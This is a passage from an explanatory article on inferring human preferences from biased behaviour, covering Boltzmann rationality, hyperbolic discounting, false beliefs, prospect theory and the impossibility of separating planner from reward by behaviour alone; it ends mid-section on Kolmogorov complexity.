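# Correcting learned human preferences for cognitive bias, and whether the result is an informed preference

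## What does it mean to correct a preference for bias?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose, say or rate. Its methods usually assume that people's choices follow their wants, apart from occasional mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe a case where this assumption fails, in which someone smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program trained on records of the smoker's behavior could learn to predict it very well and still miss what the smoker values. Correcting a preference for bias means modelling how failings such as temptation or false belief affect a person's choices, and allowing for those effects when inferring what the person wants.

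Training usually rewards a program only for predicting what a person does, not for understanding why. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of learning values from behaviour, point out that nobody observes a person's values directly. A program can therefore predict actions correctly while being wrong about the values behind them. This does no harm in some uses. A shop deciding how many packets to stock only needs to forecast what the smoker will buy, whether or not he regrets it. The error becomes a problem when a program acts on his behalf. An assistant that orders his groceries and has inferred from his past behaviour that he likes smoking will add cigarettes to the basket and perhaps find him a cheaper supplier.

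Paul Christiano, writing about AI systems meant to decide better than the people they learn from, argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces that person, mistakes included. To do better, a system needs what Christiano calls "the main affair", a model of the mistakes that specifies what to keep and what to throw away.

### Reward function, policy and planner

Three objects describe the smoker. A *reward function* is a numerical score over outcomes that represents what he wants, such as 0 for an evening with a cigarette and 1 for an evening without. Neither number means anything on its own, since adding ten to both or doubling both leaves the ranking of the two evenings unchanged. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, so it fully describes his behaviour. For example, he lights up with probability 0.95 in the morning break and probability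 zero on a long flight. The *planner* is the process, biased or not, that turns the reward function into the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where the planner p maps a reward function R to a policy π. By their definition, p contains everything rational, irrational or biased about a person, and R contains only what the person wants.

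The division matters because different pairs can end in the same behaviour. Take a perfectly rational planner and a reward function that ranks smoking above abstaining, and the result is a daily smoker. Take a planner that gives too much weight to whatever pleasure is nearest, together with a reward function that ranks abstaining higher, and the result may also be a daily smoker. (One standard description of the second planner is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of later rewards falls along a curve that is steep at first, so that preferences reverse as a reward comes near.)

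*Reward inference* starts with an assumed planner and works backwards from a person's choices to the reward function behind them. Researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning when the data are sequences of actions, such as a recorded drive. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. Someone who compares two robot movements chooses between those two, while someone who demonstrates a movement implicitly chooses it from every movement they could have made. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have left it running.

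The inferred preference depends heavily on the planner the program assumes. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone travels to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes he knew the opening hours must explain the trip some other way, and may conclude that he wanted a walk. The error is in the planner, which assumes full knowledge when the person had a false belief, and not in the record of the trip, which is accurate. *Misspecification* is any such mismatch between the planner a method assumes and the one the person uses.

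### The Boltzmann model

The planner that methods most often assume is *Boltzmann rationality*, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. It holds that people choose better options more often, with random rather than systematic errors. In the form that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, multiplied by a number β. With only two options, A and B, this becomes

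P(A over B) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)))

and dividing top and bottom by exp(β r(A)) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and β, the *rationality parameter*, measures how reliably choices follow reward. At β = 0, each option has probability one half, whatever the rewards. As β grows without limit, the probability that the person chooses the better option approaches one. For values in between, the person errs more often the closer the two rewards are.

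Reward inference needs the formula the other way round:

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) × ln(P(A over B) / P(B over A))

Suppose a person chooses option A two times in three. The odds are 2 to 1, so at β = 1 the reward gap in favor of A is ln 2, about 0.69. If the person chose A nine times in ten, the gap would be ln 9, about 2.2. At β = 2 each gap halves, because the choice frequencies determine only the product of β and the gap. Setting β to 1 therefore sets the unit of reward and doesn't measure how rational the person is.

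If someone chooses A every time, the odds are infinite and the calculation fails. The usual remedy is Bayesian. The program starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible reward functions, and updates it after each choice. The estimate then rises steadily as the person keeps choosing A, but remains finite.

Jeon and colleagues derive this formula as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least, for a person whose choices on average come within a fixed margin of the best available reward. A wider margin means a lower β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the formula obeys Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. The formula is also easy to compute with, and it is used well beyond robotics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons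 of outputs, A and B are two answers to the same prompt and the person choosing is a rater.

### Why random error averages out and bias does not

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard of rationality. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a bias differs from a random mistake, for a simplified smoker who each evening either smokes once or abstains.

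Suppose he wants to abstain, with a reward lead of ln 2 at β = 1, and his errors are random. On average he abstains on two evenings in three, though in a given month he may lapse more or less often. A single evening is weak evidence of his preference. Over thirty evenings with the expected twenty abstentions, the estimated lead is 0.69 with a standard error of about 0.39. Over 3,000 evenings in the same proportion, the standard error is about 0.04. The lapses are still in the record, but the formula already includes a one-in-three chance of a lapse, and chance variation in their number averages out over many evenings, so the estimate converges on the true lead.

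Suppose he also has a craving that raises the pull of the cigarette by 2 ln 2, about 1.39, at the moment of choice every evening, but by stipulation is no part of what he wants. The gap that drives his behaviour is now ln 2 − 2 ln 2 = −ln 2, so he smokes on two evenings in three. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers a lead of 0.69 for smoking, when the true lead is 0.69 for not smoking. Three thousand evenings shrink the standard error exactly as before, but the estimate converges on the true lead minus the pull of the craving, and more evenings of the same kind cannot separate the two.

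The extra data also make the program more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that he values abstaining over smoking by ln 2 or the reverse, and starts with even odds. Under the Boltzmann formula, each cigarette doubles the odds that he prefers smoking, and each abstention halves them. After twenty cigarettes and ten abstentions, the odds are 2^10, or 1,024, to 1 in favour of a preference he does not have.

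Changing β does not fix this, because for any positive β, the option the smoker takes more often comes out ahead. At β = 0.5, for example, the program treats his choices as noisier and doubles smoking's lead to 1.39. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the assumption, made by using a fixed β, that every departure from reward is uniform random noise.

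The same division holds for raters. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), neural networks often tolerate random mislabelling with a moderate loss in performance, but a bias that many raters share introduces a directional error that standard training does not remove. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures such a bias in log-odds, the unit used in the worked case above. If a reward model can match the choice probabilities of the population that supplied the comparisons, any bias in those comparisons carries over to the reward.

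### Four kinds of preference

A *revealed preference* is the preference read directly off a person's choices. A smoker's revealed preference, for example, is to smoke. The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, and it is often sufficient. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a ten-year-old who reveals a legitimate preference for a flavour when she chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla. It contrasts her with a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average report that such stock is less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice may reveal confusion about risk as well as what she wants from her savings.

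A *stated preference* is the one a person reports when asked. The smoker might tell his doctor that he wants to quit and tell a friend outside a bar that he enjoys smoking. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) lists known weaknesses of asking people what they prefer, including that they may not answer honestly and that the wording of a question can influence the reply. Even so, a person may want a machine to follow his stated preferences. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes users who think an AI system could do better than they do themselves, and who might sensibly tell it to "do as I say, not as I do".

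A *corrected preference* is what a method infers after allowing for the biases it models. If the planner includes a craving worth 1.39, the record of smoking on two evenings in three now yields a lead of 0.69 for abstaining. If the craving is worth only 0.5, the same record yields a lead of 0.19 for smoking. A corrected preference therefore always depends on the method and its account of the bias, and any bias missing from that account stays in the result. Economists call the general approach structural estimation, and Beshears and colleagues describe it as having two parts. The first is a model of behaviour, including mistakes, with parameters to estimate from data. The second is a set of normative axioms that determine which of the estimated parameters count toward the person's real preferences. In the smoker's case, the second part is the stipulation that his craving does not count.

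An *informed preference* is the one a person would have with the relevant facts and sound reasoning, though accounts differ on the exact conditions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an AI system that follows informed preferences as one that does what I would want "if I were rational and informed". A smoker may underrate the damage to his lungs, or he may believe that the misery of quitting lasts for years when it would pass sooner. If these beliefs were corrected, he might want to quit more than he does now, or he might still want to smoke. Gabriel notes, following Hume, that full information and instrumental rationality are compatible with any end, including one that harms the person who holds it.

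Gabriel also observes that reaching informed preferences means applying a corrective lens to observable preferences, but informed and corrected preferences are defined differently. A corrected preference is the output of a procedure run on data, whereas an informed preference depends on a condition that the person may never meet. A second smoker might feel no craving, enjoy every cigarette and believe that smoking is harmless. Correcting for temptation would not change his preference, which would still be uninformed.

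Other writers use different terms, and the meanings differ slightly. Beshears and colleagues define *normative preferences* as those that represent a person's actual interests. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* uses *deep preferences* for those that would best satisfy the user's deep values and commitments. Horter and colleagues want to learn the *underlying preferences* that a person would express if the bias were absent. These are close to what a corrected preference is meant to estimate, and they require no further information about the world.

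### Recovery and standing

One question is whether a method recovers the preference behind biased choices. If the first smoker does rank abstaining above smoking by 0.69, the method succeeds when it returns a figure near that, which depends on how well its planner matches his. In a simulation, the programmer can check the answer against the reward function they wrote, but nobody has the true figure for a living smoker.

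A method can recover a person's preference perfectly even if that preference is not an informed one. Suppose the method returns exactly 0.69, but the smoker wants to quit only because he blames cigarettes for a cough caused by the damp in his flat. The method has made no error, since he does have that preference. But he might lose it if he learned about the damp, then regain it for a better reason if he learned more about his lungs.

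## How is a known bias built into preference learning?

Correcting for the smoker's craving was easy because the example specified its strength. For a real person the strength is unknown, so researchers usually assume the form of the bias and infer its strength from the person's choices. They write a planner that would produce the mistake, with an adjustable number for its severity. A program then calculates how probable the person's recorded choices would be under each of many combinations of reward function, beliefs and severity, and uses Bayes' rule to weigh the combinations against one another. Learning the form of the bias from the same choices is a much harder problem.

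Evans and colleagues apply this method to false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together. Discounting takes longer to explain because the formula for the discount curve does not determine how a person plans.

### Why hyperbolic discounting reverses preferences

Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor that shrinks as the reward's delay t grows. Standard reinforcement learning uses the exponential factor γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic factor is 1/(1 + kt), and a larger k means a more short-sighted person. In slides on their method, Evans and colleagues compare $70 in seven days with $80 in eight. At k = 1 per day, the $80 is worth $80/9 = $8.89 today and the $70 is worth $70/8 = $8.75, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day seven, the $70 is worth its full $70 and the $80, still a day away, is worth only $40, so the person takes the $70.

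Exponential discounting cannot produce this switch, because each extra day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same γ, whether that day is tomorrow or next year. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), this is why the standard formula misses some of the reversals that people and animals show. On the hyperbolic curve with k = 1, waiting from day seven to day eight reduces the reward's value by a ninth when viewed from today, but by half once day seven has arrived. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates a result from the 1950s that exponential discounting is the only kind under which the passage of time alone never changes a person's ranking of two streams of reward.

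Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. At k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance, so the person buys the membership. Once in the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. It is not obvious which policy is "optimal" for this person, because the answer changes after the purchase. Anyone modelling the person has to decide what the person expects their later self to do.

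### Naive and sophisticated planners

Evans and colleagues take two answers from the economics of self-control. A *naive* agent assumes that its later self will weigh things as it does now. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later self's choices correctly, including the lapses. Both follow the same pair of equations:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(a; s, d))

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

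C is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and U is the reward for doing so. The delay d is how many steps ahead the agent imagines the action. The top line is the Boltzmann model again, with β as the rationality parameter (Evans and colleagues write it as α). The second line defines the expected utility of an action recursively, as its discounted reward plus the expected utility of the next action, averaged over the state s′ the first action leads to and the action a′ the agent expects to take there.

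The two types differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent uses C(a′; s′, d + 1), which assumes it will weigh the later options as it does now, from a distance. The sophisticated agent uses C(a′; s′, 0), the rule it will follow when it makes that choice, since d is zero for both agents when they act.

Suppose someone's route to a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop. Evans and colleagues give each restaurant one reward on arrival and another a step later, and the invented figures here follow that pattern. The donut shop gives +10 and then −8, while the cafe gives +2 and then +6. The donut shop is four steps from the start and the cafe is seven. At k = 1, the values are as follows.

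| Where the walker stands | Donuts | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 | 2/8 + 6/9 = 0.92 |
| Two steps before the donut shop | 10/3 − 8/4 = 1.33 | 2/6 + 6/7 = 1.19 |
| At the donut shop's door | 10/1 − 8/2 = 6.00 | 2/4 + 6/5 = 1.70 |
| Without any discounting | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2 + 6 = 8 |

A naive walker sets out for the cafe because she values it at 0.92 and the donut shop at 0.67. Two steps before the donut shop, her preference has already reversed, and at the door she strongly prefers the donuts. She stops there and gets a total of 2 instead of 8. Her forecast is wrong because, at the start, the recursion evaluates the choice at the door with a delay of 4, so at β = 1 she predicts a 44% chance of stopping. When she reaches the door, the delay is 0 and the probability is nearly 99%.

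From the beginning, a sophisticated walker evaluates the choice at the door with a delay of 0, so she knows that the short route ends in donuts. If a nine-step route to the cafe keeps well away from the shop, it is worth 2/10 + 6/11 = 0.75 to her, more than the 0.67 she expects from the short route, so she takes the detour. An eleven-step detour would be worth only 0.63, so she would knowingly go for the donuts. Economists have an older version of this idea. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) describes Robert Pollak's approach, which treats the person at each moment as a separate player in a game and looks for an equilibrium among these players.

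### Working back from a walk to a preference

To infer a preference, Evans and colleagues describe a possible walker by a list θ, which contains her reward function U, her beliefs about the world p(s), her type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), k and β. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The prior P(θ) treats each item as independent and spreads probability evenly over a bounded range. The program divides the continuous quantities into a grid and computes the probability of the observed path for every combination. The result is a *joint posterior*, which gives a probability for each whole combination and so shows which rewards go with which beliefs and which strength of bias. Evans and colleagues write the planner as a short program in which one function chooses actions and another computes expected utility by calling the first. A researcher can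 model another kind of bias by editing the planner, without changing the inference procedure.

If everyone going to the cafe has to pass the donut store, a walk that ends at the store reveals little about whether the walker set out for donuts. The town in the experiments therefore has a second branch of the donut store, slightly nearer the start. A walker called Alice ignores the nearer branch, takes the shortest route toward the cafe, and then goes into the farther branch. Someone who had simply wanted donuts would have gone to the nearer one.

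If we treat the cafe's later reward as an unknown x, the walker's path puts limits on it, keeping k = 1 and the invented donut rewards as before and ignoring random error. She set out for the cafe, so 2/8 + x/9 must exceed 0.67, which makes x greater than 3.75. She stopped at the donut shop, so 2/4 + x/5 must be less than 6, which makes x less than 27.5. Everywhere in that range, the cafe's undiscounted total is more than 5.75, against 2 for the donuts, so the program infers that she prefers the cafe even though she ate donuts.

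The strength of the bias is also uncertain. If x is 6, a walker with k below about 0.3 would have walked past the donuts, so this walker must be at least that short-sighted. A more attractive cafe would need a larger k to explain the same lapse. Evans and colleagues find a similar balance between the cafe's value and k for Beth, a second walker, who takes a long detour to the cafe. She would have gone straight for donuts if the cafe were worth little to her, and she could have walked past them safely if it were worth a great deal relative to k.

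Beth's beliefs could also explain her detour, which leads past a noodle shop that is closed in one version of the example. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. The posterior therefore links what she believed to what she likes. Her path suggests that she likes noodles if she was confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. The program also uses Bayes' rule to update the beliefs of a person in the model when they observe something new, so Beth can discover the closed door and change her plan.

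### Donuts twice, the cafe once

One test uses three walks by the same person, who eats donuts on two of them and eats at the cafe on the third. A program that ignores time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The full model assigns a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) to the walker preferring the cafe. This probability rises when Evans and colleagues choose a prior that makes large random errors less likely, because noise is the main rival explanation.

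Evans and colleagues then showed the three walks to 50 people and asked which restaurant the walker preferred. The cafe got 54% of the answers, or 27 people against 23. They report a 95% margin of 7 points, but that is about one standard error for a sample of 50, and a 95% margin would be about 14. Even the reported margin includes a 50-50 split. They conclude that there is little support for the simple rule that people value most what they choose most, yet 23 of their 50 subjects gave the answer that follows from this rule.

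The two figures also measure different things, since the 54% is the share of people who chose an answer and the 0.59 is a degree of confidence in that answer. If all 50 subjects had been 59% confident in the cafe and had each chosen the answer they were more confident in, the share would have been 100%.

Two other experiments tested how people explain single walks. In one, 120 subjects first saw two earlier walks that suggested the person liked the cafe, and then rated explanations about yielding to temptation or avoiding it highest. In the other, 71 subjects saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations. The three leading explanations for each walk were the same in their accounts and in the model, but both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. People seem to use self-control as an explanation mostly when they already have a reason to think that the person wanted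 something else.

The walkers were figures on a map with no true preferences to check the answer against, so none of this establishes what a walker wants. The model and the observers could share the same mistake. Both might, for instance, infer too readily that someone who eats donuts would really prefer vegetables. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for further work.

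### Measuring k, and when the curve matters

A researcher can also measure the strength of the bias separately, using choices whose rewards are already known. In one test problem from *TestBED* (2026), a toolkit for designing experiments, a participant chooses between a sum today and 100 after a stated number of days. The program starts with a prior on k whose median is about 0.014 per day, at which 100 in seventy days is worth 50 now. The central 95% of the prior runs from values of k at which a reward loses half its value in under four days to values at which that takes more than three and a half years. Someone who turns down 50 today for 100 in thirty days probably has a k below 1/30, and each further answer narrows the range. The model also estimates how noisy the answers are, but it takes the sums as given, and a k measured with money may not carry over to donuts or cigarettes.

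Hyperbolic planning takes a lot of computation, and an exponential curve, which takes less, may be enough for some purposes. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies an app that chooses when to nudge someone towards a goal, such as physical therapy, and away from a nearer distraction. The paper replaces the hyperbolic factor with an exponential one whose γ is 1/(1 + k), so k = 1 becomes γ = 0.5. Under simplifying assumptions, including a predictable world and a person who makes no random errors, it proves that an app using this rate never misses a nudge the person needs, provided that the app also treats its nudges as fully effective.

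Moore and colleagues then simulated 1,000 random small worlds, each with one hyperbolic discounter. When the app had to learn how actions lead to outcomes, the exponential version earned more reward, even though the hyperbolic version predicted the person's valuations more accurately. The hyperbolic version was more sensitive to errors in what the app had learned and missed more of the necessary nudges. When they gave the app the correct model of how actions lead to outcomes, the hyperbolic version did as well as the best possible policy.

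The donut example shows why this result may not hold for inferring preferences. With γ = 0.5, the donuts are worth 0.375 from the start and the cafe 0.039. At the door, the donuts are worth 6 and the cafe 0.625. The donuts are worth 9.6 times as much as the cafe in both places, so this walker would never have set out for the cafe. The approximation errs on the side of nudging too often, which suits the app, but it removes the reversal that reveals the walker's liking for the cafe. Moore and colleagues leave preference reversals out of their model and leave open whether a well-chosen exponential rate would be enough for reward inference.

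### False beliefs about how the world responds

Beth's possible mistake about the noodle shop concerns a fact about the town. People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. A driver on ice may brake as if the road were dry, and a program that assumes she understands ice could conclude that she wanted to skid. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, put this kind of error into the planner. Their person chooses nearly optimally for the world as she imagines it:

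π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Q is the long-run value of an action and V the value of being in a state. The model is a Boltzmann chooser with exponential discounting, except for the logarithm in V, which allows for the person's random errors at later steps. The bias is in T, the *dynamics*, which give the probability of each next state after an action. Standard reward inference uses the real dynamics for T, whereas Reddy and colleagues use the dynamics the person believes in, which they estimate from behaviour.

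Reddy and colleagues do this in two stages. The person first performs tasks whose rewards the researchers already know, and the program searches for the T that makes the recorded actions most probable while keeping Q, V and T consistent with the equations above. It then holds T fixed and infers the reward in new tasks. A single training task would not be enough, because any record of actions would fit a belief that every button leads straight to the target. They therefore use many tasks with different targets, so that one T has to account for behaviour in all of them. They also try restricting T to moves that are possible in reality, which helps most when the person is confused in the same way everywhere.

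The experiment tested reward inference in a simulated grid of 49 squares. The simulated user confused the direction buttons, so she might press "left" to go left when that button moved her down. A standard method that assumed she knew the buttons learned the wrong rewards. The same method learned accurate rewards when its planner used the estimated beliefs. A rival method that estimated rewards and dynamics at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, which suggests that most of the gain came from the tasks with known rewards.

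Reddy and colleagues also ran a different test with real people. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The players' actions best fit a belief that the game runs more slowly than it does, as if they underestimated the forces on the craft. The program used that belief to infer where a player was trying to go next, then substituted the action that would take the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

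That is good evidence that the estimated beliefs are useful, but weaker evidence that players hold them, because the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is easier for anyone to land. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the true one is too hard to compute. The researchers set the game's goal themselves, so the study did not test whether the method recovers what a human player wants.

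The method also assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same throughout. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, drop that assumption and consider an observer of someone who is still learning to act well. In one version the learner is "no-regret", meaning roughly that her average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In another, her behaviour converges on a Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some inference methods in these settings and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Economists also study how to infer preferences from sequences of choices, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects their research with the machine-learning work and extends the question to beliefs.

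### Distorted risk

People also depart from expected reward when outcomes are uncertain. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, model this with cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. The theory changes how a person perceives both rewards and probabilities. The *value function* replaces a reward R with

v(R) = R^a for gains, and v(R) = −λ(−R)^b for losses

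The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1, so that the difference between 100 and 110 feels smaller than the difference between 0 and 10. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. The *probability-weighting function* replaces a probability p with

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c may differ for gains and losses. With c = 0.61, for example, a 5% chance counts as about 13% and a 95% chance as about 79%. For a gamble with several outcomes, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities, starting from the best gain and from the worst loss, and takes differences to get the weight of each outcome. Kwon and colleagues rescale these weights to sum to one, multiply them by the perceived values, and put the total into the Boltzmann formula in place of expected reward.

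In one of their experiments, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed four times in five, for an expected 21 points. A Boltzmann planner working from expected points gives the stable tower at most an even chance of being chosen, whatever the value of β. Yet a large majority of the 50 online participants chose it, and prospect theory fitted their choices much better.

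Prospect theory predicts that result only for some parameter values. With c = 0.61 and a = 0.88, the unstable tower is worth 0.26 × 105^0.88, or about 15.7, and the stable one 20^0.88, or about 14.0, so the gamble is the more likely choice under the model. With the same c and a = 0.7, the values are about 6.8 and 8.1, and the safe option is more likely. Kwon and colleagues fitted the parameters to the same choices that they used to score the model. Prospect theory adds five adjustable numbers to the Boltzmann formula, and they acknowledge that the model could overfit when data are scarce.

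Their driving study has the same weakness. Thirty people imagined returning a rental car late and approaching a yellow light. Stopping meant a late fee, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although driving on was the better bet. Prospect theory fitted these choices better than the Boltzmann model did, but both models fitted about equally well when the chance of red was 95% and stopping was the better choice. When Kwon and colleagues made one option clearly better than the other, people chose it in 93% of trials, so the more complex model seems to help mainly when the options are close in expected reward.

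A smaller experiment in the appendix is more convincing, because it tests the model on choices it has not seen. Seventeen people played two maze games under a time limit, and Kwon and colleagues fitted each player's parameters on one game and tested them on the other. Prospect theory predicted the second game better. Twelve of the 17 gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which has an expected value of only 1.25. Fifteen took a safe 0.9 or so over a route worth 1.6 points with a 5% chance of losing 10, although the risky route was worth more on average. At least ten people did both. Overweighting small probabilities could explain both choices, whereas a simple taste for risk or a simple dislike of it would not.

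A robot can use such predictions without learning what anyone wants. In a laboratory session with ten people, the robot arm that used prospect theory reached for the person's cup less often, and the pair finished sooner. But the robot knew in advance how many points each tower was worth. To learn a preference, a program has to use the model in reverse and infer unknown rewards from choices. Suppose a driver pays a $50 late fee to avoid a 5% chance of a $500 ticket. A program that assumes she minimises expected cost must infer that the ticket is at least as bad for her as losing $1,000. If the program instead assumes she treats 5% as about 13%, the risk of the ticket counts for about $66. That is more than the fee, so her choice makes sense even if the ticket is no worse for her than losing $500.

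Some earlier work does run the model in that direction. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) puts a value function based on prospect theory inside an agent that learns by trial and error, and fits the function's parameters to observed decisions. Also in 2017, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues used *coherent risk measures*, which reduce a gamble's possible losses to one number under a fixed set of consistency conditions. One example is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) develops that approach further. These measures range from ignoring risk to considering only the worst case, so they suit cautious people better than the maze players who gambled on a 5% chance.

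A person may discount hyperbolically, misjudge risk and hold false beliefs all at once. *Decoupling Time and Risk* describes a planner that can combine any discount curve with different attitudes to risk, and this planner could in principle be used in the same Bayesian method. But each added bias introduces more unknown numbers, which the program has to estimate from the same choices it uses to infer the reward.

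## Can behaviour alone separate a bias from a preference?

In every method described so far, a researcher specifies the planner in advance. The program in the donut shop example inferred how steeply Alice discounts, but the researcher had already built in the assumption that people discount. Nobody has a complete list of the biases that affect people, so it would be useful to learn the planner and the reward function together from one record of choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is impossible from behaviour alone, even with a perfect record of what the person would do in every situation.

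### Three explanations of one smoker

Take a smoker who can smoke or abstain each evening and who always smokes. Armstrong and Mindermann limit rewards to the range from −1 to 1, and they call a planner and a reward function compatible with a policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy. These pairs are all compatible with the smoker's policy:

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | What he does |
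|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (takes the higher reward) | 1 | −1 | Smokes |
| Anti-rational (takes the lower reward) | −1 | 1 | Smokes |
| Indifferent (smokes whatever the rewards) | Anything | Anything | Smokes |

An assistant that relies on the first explanation will buy him cigarettes, and one that relies on the second will throw them away. An assistant can't use the third to decide what to do, because he would smoke no matter what he wanted.

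Adding random error does not change this, since choice frequencies determine only the product of β and the reward gap. A β of 1 with a gap of 0.69 in favour of smoking predicts a cigarette on two evenings out of three, and so does a β of −1 with a gap of 0.69 in favour of abstaining. Standard methods exclude the second possibility by assuming that β is positive.

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces the policy when given the reward function. This is easy to prove, because one such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. Even a complete record of behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function.

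Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how badly an assistant could do if it acted despite this ignorance. Regret here means the gap between the reward the assistant obtains for the person and the most it could have obtained. They draw on a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its regret will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function. In the smoker's case, the worst possible regret is 2, from bringing about an outcome worth −1 when the alternative was worth 1. An assistant that supplies cigarettes on a random half of evenings has an average regret of 1 under either of the first two explanations. Any other proportion lowers the average regret under one explanation and raises it under the other.

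### Why more observation does not help

Reward inference always leaves some ambiguity, but much of it is harmless or can be resolved with more observation. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no choice. Seeing someone smoke rather than abstain does not show whether he would prefer nicotine gum to either, but offering him gum would. If people were perfectly rational, observing them in enough different environments would answer every question of this kind.

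The ambiguity about planners persists. Suppose the smoker takes the gum. A rational smoker would take it because gum has the highest reward of the three options. An anti-rational smoker, who picks the option with the lowest reward, would also take it if every reward were reversed, because gum would then have the lowest. The same argument works for any set of options in any environment. The indifferent planner only needs a longer list of what he does in each environment.

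If two explanations give every observation the same probability, Bayesian updating never changes the odds between them. An observer who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the rational smoker will still be at 99 to 1 after a lifetime of evenings. That confidence may be justified, but it comes entirely from the observer's prior. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the theorem's two authors, compares the explanations to two physical theories that make identical predictions. Either theory is enough for making predictions, but an assistant deciding whether to buy cigarettes needs to know which explanation is right.

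Christiano had reached a similar conclusion less formally in 2015. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asked how to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy" goal inference problem because it removes every practical difficulty with data, and he considered it wide open. The table would already contain the person's answer to any question, so an interview would add nothing.

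Christiano's reason is that people "are not rational agents with some noise on top". Their decisions come from many interacting processes that evolved for reproduction, and he expects that describing how they fall short of rationally pursuing fixed goals would be as hard as describing all of their behaviour. A principled search for what the brain optimises might well return "reproductive success" rather than what people prefer. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city.

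This argument is weaker than the theorem because it shows only that the problem is hard. Christiano allows that cognitive science might one day solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question is badly defined.

### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest one, and an anti-rational smoker seems unnecessarily complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this intuition using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

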